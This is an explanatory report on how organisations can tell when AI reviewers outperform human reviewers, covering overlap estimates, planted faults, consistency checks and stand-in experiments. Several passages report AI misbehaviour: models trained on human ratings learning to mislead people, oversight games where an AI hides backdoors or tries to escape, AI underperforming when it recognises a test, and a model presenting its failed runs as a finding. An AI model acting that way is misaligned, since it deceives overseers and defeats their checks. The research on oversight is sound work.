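The method assumes that the AI is as likely to find a fault that people missed as one they found. In practice, both tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones, so the method underestimates the total and overstates the share that each has caught. Suppose the changes in the example contain another 30 faults that neither the people nor the AI can recognise. The counts are still 40, 15 and 12, so the formula still gives 50, but the true total is 80. The AI has caught 50% of the faults instead of 80%, and the people have caught 19% instead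 of 30%.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this error can be. It uses 1,000 bugs from open-source projects, 500 that human reviewers caught before the change was merged and 500 that were found only afterwards. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its top five comments on each change.

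The AI therefore found 719 bugs, including 398 that people had also found. The formula estimates the total as 500 × 719 / 398, or about 903 bugs, when there were actually 1,000, so it puts the AI's recall at 80% instead of 72%. That error is modest, but the true error could be larger because the collection leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed.

The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs they had missed, so the data don't show what share of all bugs people catch. The AI's 72% doesn't carry over to other code either. On two large private code collections at one company, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project, which explained about a fifth of the drop. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the strongest AI reviewer tested found only about a third of a different set of real defects.

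Two runs of the same AI make a particularly bad pair for the overlap method. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna repeatedly on their 20 projects. An average run reported 2,774 bugs, and a second run repeated 57% of them. The formula then gives a total of about 4,900. But an average run also found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and using the maintainers as the second reviewer gives a total of about 36,500. (Both figures treat every AI finding as real, whereas checks on several models suggest that about 85% are.)

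The first estimate is probably far too low, because runs of one model tend to find the same bugs. The second is probably too high, because the AI and the maintainers concentrated on different kinds of bug. AI systems reported more wrong arithmetic and faulty comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that couldn't handle input it was supposed to accept. Maintainers also fix only what they consider worth fixing, so not every bug they left alone is one they missed.

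Different AI models can also miss the same errors. Zietsman tested four AI reviewers on software that broke the medical record-keeping rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. All four missed the bug in all five attempts. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, none of the five models found anything in 19 of the 150 samples.

An organisation can use planted faults to check the overlap estimate. If the people and the AI miss the same planted faults more often than they would by chance, they probably tend to miss the same real faults too, and the estimated total is best treated as a minimum.

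### Why a low rejection rate proves little

More often, companies that use AI reviewers report what programmers do with the comments. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer checks every code change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) reported that 52.7% of the reviewer's comments led the programmer to change the code. The figure was 46% when OpenAI's Codex had written the whole change and 53% when a person had written it.

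These numbers are hard to interpret. A programmer may ignore a comment that is right but trivial, or follow one that is wrong, especially if an AI also makes the correction. OpenAI accepted lower recall to avoid false alarms, so the comments leave out faults the AI was less sure of.

One of OpenAI's tests did measure recall, but its test set contained only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The test therefore can't show how often the newer reviewer catches faults the earlier one missed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test also could not show whether any new finding by the AI was correct. They warn that teams may start to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee.

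Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer. This doesn't show how many of the additional changes that received comments contained serious faults. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones.

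Anthropic also reported that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect. That could mean that the AI is almost always right, or that the engineers rarely check. If they never reject a correct finding, then

share marked incorrect = share of findings that are false × share of false findings that engineers notice

Two invented companies show the problem.

| | Accurate AI, careful engineers | Inaccurate AI, careless engineers |
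|---|---|---|
| Findings that are false | 1% | 20% |
| False findings that engineers notice | 90% | 4% |
| All findings marked incorrect | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Planted false findings noticed, out of 50 | 45 | 2 |

The rejection rates are almost identical, although one AI invents 20 times as many faults as the other. The bottom row shows how to tell the companies apart. Someone writes 50 plausible but false findings, mixes them with the AI's real output and counts how many the engineers reject. Dividing the ordinary rejection rate by this catch rate gives the share of the AI's own findings that are false, which is 1% for the first company and 20% for the second. The engineers should learn which findings were planted before they change any code.

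Anthropic is probably closer to the first company than to the second, because engineers who try to fix a fault that doesn't exist will often notice. They are less likely to notice when an AI also writes the fix. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many changes got a quick skim instead of a close reading, which gives some reason for concern.

Kwon used planted false findings to test the procedure that scored the AI reviewers' output. The procedure rejected all 12 fabricated findings and kept 11 of 12 real ones. Because the sample is small, the true detection rate could be as low as 75%, as Kwon notes. The check was still worth making, because Kwon's earlier scoring by hand had recorded six verdicts on findings from four runs that had produced no answer.

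### Signs that people are reviewing less closely

Public records on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, show how much people comment on each other's changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared early 2024, before AI tools that write whole changes were common, with late 2025 through June 2026.

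| | Comments per line by human reviewers, relative to early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Changes without detected AI use | 46% |
| Changes with detected AI use | 36% |

Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, the same share as before. So people were approving changes as regularly as before but saying much less about each line. For accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, which are usually run by a program, people reviewed fewer than 30% of changes, down from about half in early 2024. Only 42 accounts were in this group.

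Reviewers may be leaving fewer comments per line because they are spreading the same effort over far more code. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or nearly three times as much. If comments per line on that code fell to 46% of their earlier level, the total number of comments would still have risen by about 30%. AI-written code may also need fewer comments, or programmers may now fix problems with an AI's help before anyone else sees them.

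*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. But for 40.1% of the AI-written changes, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had asked for it. Whether AI-written changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

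Counting comments therefore can't show how well people review code. *Comprehension Audits* proposes testing directly whether they understand it. Auditors would choose a piece of finished work and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to produce the answers. If they failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work until they had fixed the gap in their understanding.

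A fairly small number of random audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a share p of all work would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

It takes 17 audits to have a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

No company has yet tried these audits, which test something different from planted errors. A reviewer may understand a change well and still overlook a bug in it. But reviewers who can't explain what the code does probably can't tell its good parts from its bad ones, so a failed audit would be a warning of the third crossover.

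### Looking again at work that people approved

Organisations can also ask an AI to re-examine work that has already passed human review. Each confirmed fault is one the reviewers missed, so organisations can find missed errors without planting any.

OpenAI ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless" for use in ChatGPT's training. Most of the answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor read the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

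This suggests that CriticGPT found errors that another human reading would have missed, but the two percentages have different denominators. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it had done so in a quarter of the answers, for example, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of the total, no more than the second contractor found unaided. Automation bias may also have led some contractors to accept incorrect critiques.

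In a case from cryptography, the fault itself is less open to doubt. HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, designed so that even a quantum computer could not forge the signature. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

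The designers had every reason to defend their scheme, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the weakness was real. An AI and a researcher found in 60 hours something the expert reviewers had missed in two years. But estimating a catch rate from this success would require knowing how many other approved schemes the model had examined without finding anything, and how many of its suspected weaknesses turned out to be false. It is also unclear what the model would have found without the researcher.

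An organisation can estimate how often reviewers miss faults by drawing a random sample of approved work and recording the result for every item, including those where nobody finds a fault. The AI and a new human reviewer each re-examine every item, the human with a fixed amount of time. The human review is a baseline, because any second look finds some faults that the first one missed. If the AI finds 30 confirmed faults in 200 approved changes and the new reviewers find 25, most of the AI's apparent advantage comes from looking again. If the new reviewers find only 5, the AI is probably catching faults that reviewers at this level don't see.

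## Signals when nobody can mark the answers

The methods described so far need an outcome, a trusted answer key or someone who can confirm that a reported fault is real. Some tasks have none of these. Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 today, and a long technical analysis may be beyond every available expert. At the third crossover, reviewers can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, so they can't tell from their verdicts that they have reached it. An organisation then has to rely on indirect signals, all of which can have other causes.

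### When experts' edits stop helping

Experts who once improved an AI's answers may find that they no longer can. In the 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, and OpenAI's contractors didn't measurably improve CriticGPT's critiques by editing them.

The experts may still have recognised bad answers, because good and bad edits can cancel out. If the AI is right 89.4% of the time, the invented reviewer from earlier corrects about 8 answers in every 100 and spoils about 8 others. The reviewer's edits don't improve accuracy overall, even though the reviewer catches three-quarters of the AI's mistakes. So edits that no longer help are a sign of the second crossover, which may come long before the third.

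Looking at what the experts change is more informative. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients' questions, and all of them cut wordy or repetitive passages. One remarked that the AI would give the same "no" as a doctor, but at great length. Such edits can help patients, but they don't show that the doctor found a medical mistake, so an organisation should count changes of substance separately from changes of wording.

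If experts stop changing the substance of an AI's drafts, the AI may be making few mistakes, the experts may be short of time, or they may no longer see the mistakes. An organisation can narrow down the explanation by mixing in drafts from an older model or drafts with planted errors. Experts who correct those are still reading carefully and can recognise at least some faults. The organisation can also have two experts edit the same drafts separately. If they often change the same claim in opposite directions, at least one of them is often wrong, and their edits are a poor guide to which answers are bad.

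### When reviewers need AI to check AI

Reviewers may also reach a point where they can't check an AI's claims without using AI themselves. Some scientists did this in a study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, along with the criticisms human peer reviewers had made before publication. Three AI models reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files and any code. Forty-five scientists from matching fields then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms.

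| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but GPT-5.2 had the largest share of criticisms that met all three standards. The rules may have helped it, because each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine and included minor points.

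These ratings are only as reliable as the scientists' judgments of whether each criticism was correct. They could often tell by reading the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, and a scientist pointed to the equation that corrected it. Claims about code were harder to check. On one paper, a scientist had Claude check four such claims, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 had made. Another scientist didn't run the code and assumed the authors hadn't made the mistake the AI reported.

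Two scientists could look at the same files and still reach different answers. GPT-5.2 had criticised the data files supplied with one paper's code. One scientist found all the files in the download. The other found them empty there but complete on GitHub, and thought the AI had probably meant the empty ones.

The scientists may have lacked time rather than ability. They spent about seven minutes per rating, counting both ratings when two scientists rated the same paper, and half of the papers came with 18 or more code files. One scientist was impressed that an AI had read the code, which the scientist said would take a human reviewer too long. To find out whether time or ability is the limit, an organisation could give experts several days to check a random sample of claims without AI. If they then reach clear verdicts that agree with each other, checking is slow but still possible. If they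 still can't, the organisation has much stronger evidence of the third crossover.

A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't by itself show that an AI judge can check answers. Kim and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about whether a criticism was correct in 87.9% of cases, while the scientists agreed with each other in 85.8%. Both figures are high mainly because the scientists rated most criticisms correct (about 89% of them, based on their level of agreement beyond chance). A program that called every criticism correct would therefore have matched the scientists about as often as Claude did.

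A second AI may also miss the same problems as the first. When the researchers compared individual criticisms from two different reviewers of a paper, they found the same point in 21% of comparisons between AI models and 3% of comparisons between humans. The models listed fewer criticisms, but that would explain only about a twofold difference, not a sevenfold one.

### When the AI's answers contradict each other

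If two of an AI's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this principle to test models with questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

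Researchers first looked for contradictions in chess, where programs are far better than people and nobody can reliably mark a single move. Swapping White's and Black's positions should not change how good the position is for the player about to move. Leela Chess Zero, one such program, rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. After this swap, its ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Larger contradictions were rarer, but some were severe. In one game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move it had recommended.

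An AI can be far ahead of its reviewers and still make mistakes that a beginner could recognise. Letting the program examine eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A targeted search found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling, so a low count may only mean that nobody looked hard enough.

For yes-or-no questions, contradictions set an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose an organisation asks an AI many questions, each together with its opposite, and the AI contradicts itself on a share v of these pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so

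AI's accuracy ≤ 1 − v/2

If the AI contradicts itself on 20% of the pairs, it is right at most 90% of the time. If reviewers have scored 95% on similar questions with known answers, the AI has probably not overtaken them. But if there are no contradictions, the upper limit on its accuracy is 100%, and even an AI that got both questions in every pair wrong would pass the test. Consistency checks can therefore provide evidence against a first crossover, but they can't show that one has happened.

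Fluri and colleagues also tested language models that are now long out of date. GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. The researchers also tried to make GPT-4's forecasts more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite question and answer both together. The table shows how often it still strongly contradicted itself.

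| Type of check | Normal instructions | Told to consider the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| The same question in different words | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction helped with the check it was written for but not clearly with the others, where the increases may be due to chance. An AI trained to pass one kind of check may therefore look more reliable than it is.

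*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters' consistency with their accuracy once the outcomes were known. One check used the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Forecasters that broke this rule less tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. A simpler check tested whether the chances given to an event and its opposite added up to 1. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that did better on the check tended to be less accurate.

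Part of the strong correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models tend to do better at both. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would pass several of the checks while giving no useful information.

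More consistent models can even make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For instance, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered it. On a separate set of medical cases, the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on ordinary tests. Ten models are a small sample, and the result doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

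Asking the same question again has a similar limit, because it can expose an AI that is guessing but not one that keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where a model's standard answer is wrong and 15 further attempts all give the same answer.

A model may also contradict itself for reasons other than a lack of ability. Its answers vary somewhat each time it is asked the same question, although this explained less than a fifth of the strong contradictions that Fluri and colleagues found when they reworded questions. Two versions of a question may also differ in meaning. An organisation should therefore ask each question several times and have people check the question pairs. It should also keep some types of check secret from the developers and find out whether consistency predicts accuracy on similar questions with known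 answers.

### When approval rises but accuracy doesn't

Reviewers may approve more of an AI's answers because the AI has become more accurate or because its wrong answers have become more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports a case of the second. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human ratings described earlier, models were better at convincing people that their answers were right but no more accurate.

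Let a be the AI's accuracy, s the share of right answers that reviewers approve and t the share of wrong ones. Then

approval rate = a·s + (1 − a)·t

In the invented example below, reviewers initially approve 75% of an AI's answers, and this approval rate could rise to 84% in two ways.

| | At first | AI becomes more accurate | AI becomes more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 70% | 88% | 70% |
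| Right answers approved | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers approved | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| All answers approved | 75% | 84% | 84% |

An organisation can't tell these two cases apart from the approval rate alone, which could also rise because the work became easier or the reviewers more hurried. To tell them apart, it has to measure s and t on answers whose correctness it can establish. It can then subtract t from the approval rate and divide by s − t, the same correction as for adjudicators' errors. In the last column, this gives (84 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 70%, so the AI has not improved. The known answers have to come from the current model, because reviewers who easily reject an older model's mistakes may still accept the new one's. As with adjudicators, the correction fails at the third crossover, when s and t are equal.

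### Using less expert people as stand-ins

Experiments on this problem need overseers who can't judge the AI's answers and specialists who can. Researchers use less expert people as stand-ins for future overseers, and choose an AI that knows more than these people but less than the specialists. This design is called *sandwiching*, because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups.

In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues tested people on exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts. People who could talk to a language model did better than people working alone or the model alone. This suggested that people can get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do.

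*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for part of the result. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Participants may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. This strategy takes no skill at judging the AI, and it will help less as AI systems come to know more of what people know.

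The researchers then ran two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), subjects most people know little about. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after talking to an OpenAI model. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People's accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers, so by this measure they were past the second crossover.

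The participants had not reached the third. They got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Together with their overall score, this implies that they sided with the model about 82% of the time when it was right and 62% when it was wrong. In 40 of those 72 conversations, they got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer, so they had no mistake to catch. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against an AI that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

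Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better when the model's original answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%.

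After researching GPT-4's answers, people were more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that when people found support for any claim in an answer, they became more confident in its conclusion. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. So an organisation can't assume that reviewers with more time and a search engine will catch an AI's mistakes.

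Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the answers, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that people do better without the AI's answer, but an organisation could test this by having some reviewers do their research before they see it.

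These experiments measure what happens when people oversee an AI that knows more than they do. They can't show whether specialists will succeed once an AI has overtaken them too. The stand-ins lacked knowledge that already existed, and the second group could look for it online, but specialists might have to judge ideas nobody has written about. Specialists do have methods and experience that the stand-ins lacked, though, so they might do better. The experiments also need an answer key from people who can still judge the task, and they used models that were not trying to deceive anyone.

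### How oversight changes as the gap grows

A stand-in experiment tests oversight at a single gap in ability between overseer and AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models what happens as that gap grows. In the paper's games, one AI model tries to get past an overseer, which is usually the weaker model. Each model gets two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. As in chess, the difference between the overseer's rating and its opponent's gives the chance that oversight succeeds.

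The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model has enough general ability to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens when further ability no longer helps. Oversight gets harder as models improve if ability helps the opponent more than it helps the overseer.

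In the Debate game, more able judges did better, while more able debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, where one model hides a harmful function in a program and another looks for it, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot, so the overseers' falling success rate in this game didn't mean that they were getting worse at judging code.

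Engels and colleagues also studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. In one example, the overseer would be 200 rating points ahead of an opponent with the same general ability, but the AI it oversees is 500 points more able. If each point of ability adds one rating point, the overseer is 300 points behind and succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, each step succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With two models in between, the overall success rate falls to 16%, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

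The table gives the researchers' estimates for nested oversight when the strongest AI is 400 points more able than the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
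| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Even the figure for Debate is modest, since a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time. Success rates fall further when the gap is larger.

The percentages don't apply directly to human reviewers, because AI models played every role and the games are much simpler than real work. The method is easier to transfer. An organisation could have its reviewers check models of increasing ability on tasks with known answers, and record how quickly the reviewers get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The curve would give some warning of the third crossover, although the trend might change for models more capable than those tested. An AI that recognises a test may also perform below its full ability.

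## Deciding that the crossover has happened and changing the reviewer's job

An organisation that has tested its reviewers and its AI still has to decide when to act on the results. If the people in charge wait until they have seen the scores to set a rule, they can always find a reason to ask for another test or to end review early.

### A rule written before the test

The rule should settle these points:

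- which task the test covers, and how much time and information each side gets
- which types of case will get separate verdicts
- how to measure success, including how many false alarms are as bad as one missed fault
- how large a lead the AI needs, and how certain that lead has to be
- who makes the decision
- what result would bring the old form of review back

The threshold should be based on the second crossover, because review can still help after the first. An organisation could end routine review of a case type once the AI alone makes fewer errors than the reviewer and AI together, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. It could also accept slightly worse results to save time, provided it sets the margin beforehand, as the Swedish mammography researchers did.

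The people who sell or run the AI shouldn't make this decision, nor should the reviewers whose jobs depend on it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes rules for AI systems that write, defend and attack software. The rules assign such decisions to a named "accountable owner" who is independent of the team that builds or operates the models. Ghanem's framework is an argument that no experiment has yet tested.

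Each new model needs a new test, because a model that is better on average can be worse at a particular task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on an index that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A company that switched to the model with the higher overall score might get one that is worse at software engineering, and its test results from the old model would not apply to the new one.

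### What waiting costs

Suppose an organisation handles 10,000 cases a year. Its reviewers and AI together are right 94% of the time, and the AI alone would be right 96% of the time. For each year the organisation delays changing the reviewers' job, it makes 600 errors instead of 400 and also pays the reviewers.

Some errors do far more harm than others, though. Suppose the AI fails severely once in 5,000 cases, or twice a year, and reviewers catch 60% of these failures. They then prevent 1.2 severe failures a year, and

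200 / 1.2 ≈ 167

Keeping the reviewers is worthwhile only if one severe failure does more harm than about 167 ordinary errors. That is unlikely in an office that sorts customer emails, but it could easily be true in a hospital, where an ordinary error might mean an unnecessary scan and a severe one a death.

Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the AI fails severely, which is hard to measure. If a test of 1,000 cases finds no severe failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the AI would fail severely 30 times a year and the reviewers would prevent 18 of these failures. Review would then be worthwhile if one severe failure did more harm than about 11 ordinary errors. The organisation can estimate the reviewers' catch rate by planting severe errors, but it may need years of records to estimate how often real ones occur.

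### How an average hides the cases where people still help

The same 94% and 96% can come from two kinds of case with opposite results:

| | Cases a year | Reviewer and AI together | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 9,000 | 95% | 98% |
| Unusual cases | 1,000 | 85% | 78% |
| All cases | 10,000 | 94% | 96% |

The second crossover has happened for routine cases but not for unusual ones. Ending all review would reduce the errors from 600 to 400. Ending it only for routine cases would reduce them to 330, because reviewers would still improve decisions on the unusual ones.

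This works only if someone can recognise an unusual case before knowing the right answer. The organisation also has to choose the case types before it looks at the results. If it checks 20 types on which review makes no difference, about one will show a statistically significant difference by chance. Smaller groups also take longer to test, because each type needs enough cases of its own for a clear result.

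### The amateur who beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go provides an extreme example of an AI that performs well on average but has a severe weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

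The attacker lost even to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by tricking it into letting the attacker capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human, the attacker won 72% of games.

People could learn the trick too. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to beat KataGo. *Can Humans Evolve to Beat the Engines*, an online forum discussion by Berger and towforce that draws on press reports, describes how Pelrine slowly encircled one of the program's groups while distracting it with moves elsewhere. Pelrine said the program did not notice the danger even when the encirclement was nearly complete, though a human would have seen it easily.

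In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three ways to repair this weakness and trained a new attacker against each repaired program. The table shows how often the attacker won when the program considered 65,536 positions per move.

| Repair | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made examples of the trap | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo trained against each other | 42% |
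| Building a new program on a different type of neural network | 78% |

The programs trained on earlier attacks usually beat them, and new attacks took more computing power to find. But most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the same trap that a person would have found about as easy to defend against as the original. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. One attacker got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games when the program searched less deeply.

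An organisation that retests an AI only on its known failures could therefore get a nearly perfect score from a system that still has the same kind of weakness. This matters more in fraud detection, where a fraudster can search for inputs that fool a bank's AI, than in reading X-rays, where no opponent chooses the cases. In ordinary games of Go, a human who overrode KataGo's moves would almost certainly make them worse, but a reviewer who watched only for ring-shaped groups could still prevent some losses.

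### High test scores and unacceptable work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own work. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which is to choose tasks that staff regularly do, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six recent models. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

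Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round gave six models 11 tasks, and that the leading models' work met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why that is still a failure. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Even if most of the report was good, it could have misled someone who didn't know how the experiment worked.

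Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The decision covered only one kind of chart, and models still failed at designing more demanding graphics.

The test is a limited measure of overtaking. It covers few tasks at one organisation, whose staff also set the standard. A full score means the work is acceptable, so an AI could produce better work than a typical employee's first draft and still fail.

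The remaining weaknesses may also be getting harder to notice. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that AI is now close to matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick writes that the problem is no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. Reviewers who learned to look for those may need to learn to look for other weaknesses.

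### Dividing the work between people and AI

Once review has stopped helping with some cases, the organisation has three main options. It can split the cases between people and the AI, keep people only for rare or dangerous cases, or have people audit a sample of finished work.

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their three proposals:

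- The AI does the early work, such as summarising a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could change the arrangement over the course of a day. For instance, the AI could read chest X-rays first overnight, and radiologists could read them first when they are teaching. Rajpurkar and Topol call for trials in real clinics before wide adoption. The chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists supports splitting cases between the AI and radiologists, since it found that most cases were best left to one or the other alone.

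Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI, so he has a commercial interest in medical AI. In Orenstein (2025), *Getting Along With AI*, he also cautions that the evidence on radiologists' biases comes from narrow tools, and that systems able to detect many conditions at once might work better with people. Curtis Langlotz draws a different lesson from studies in which AI alone did better than AI with experts: clinicians need training in how to use it. If training works, an organisation that splits the work between clinicians and AI too soon would miss the benefit of having them work together.

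Langlotz does think AI might work without oversight on screening images that are almost certainly normal. Disease is rarer in screening than in an emergency department, so a patient the AI clears is less likely to be ill. Suppose an AI finds 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. If 1% of patients have the disease, about one in 890 of those it clears will be ill. If 30% have it, about one in 22 will be. The same AI could therefore reasonably clear patients alone in screening but not in an emergency department.

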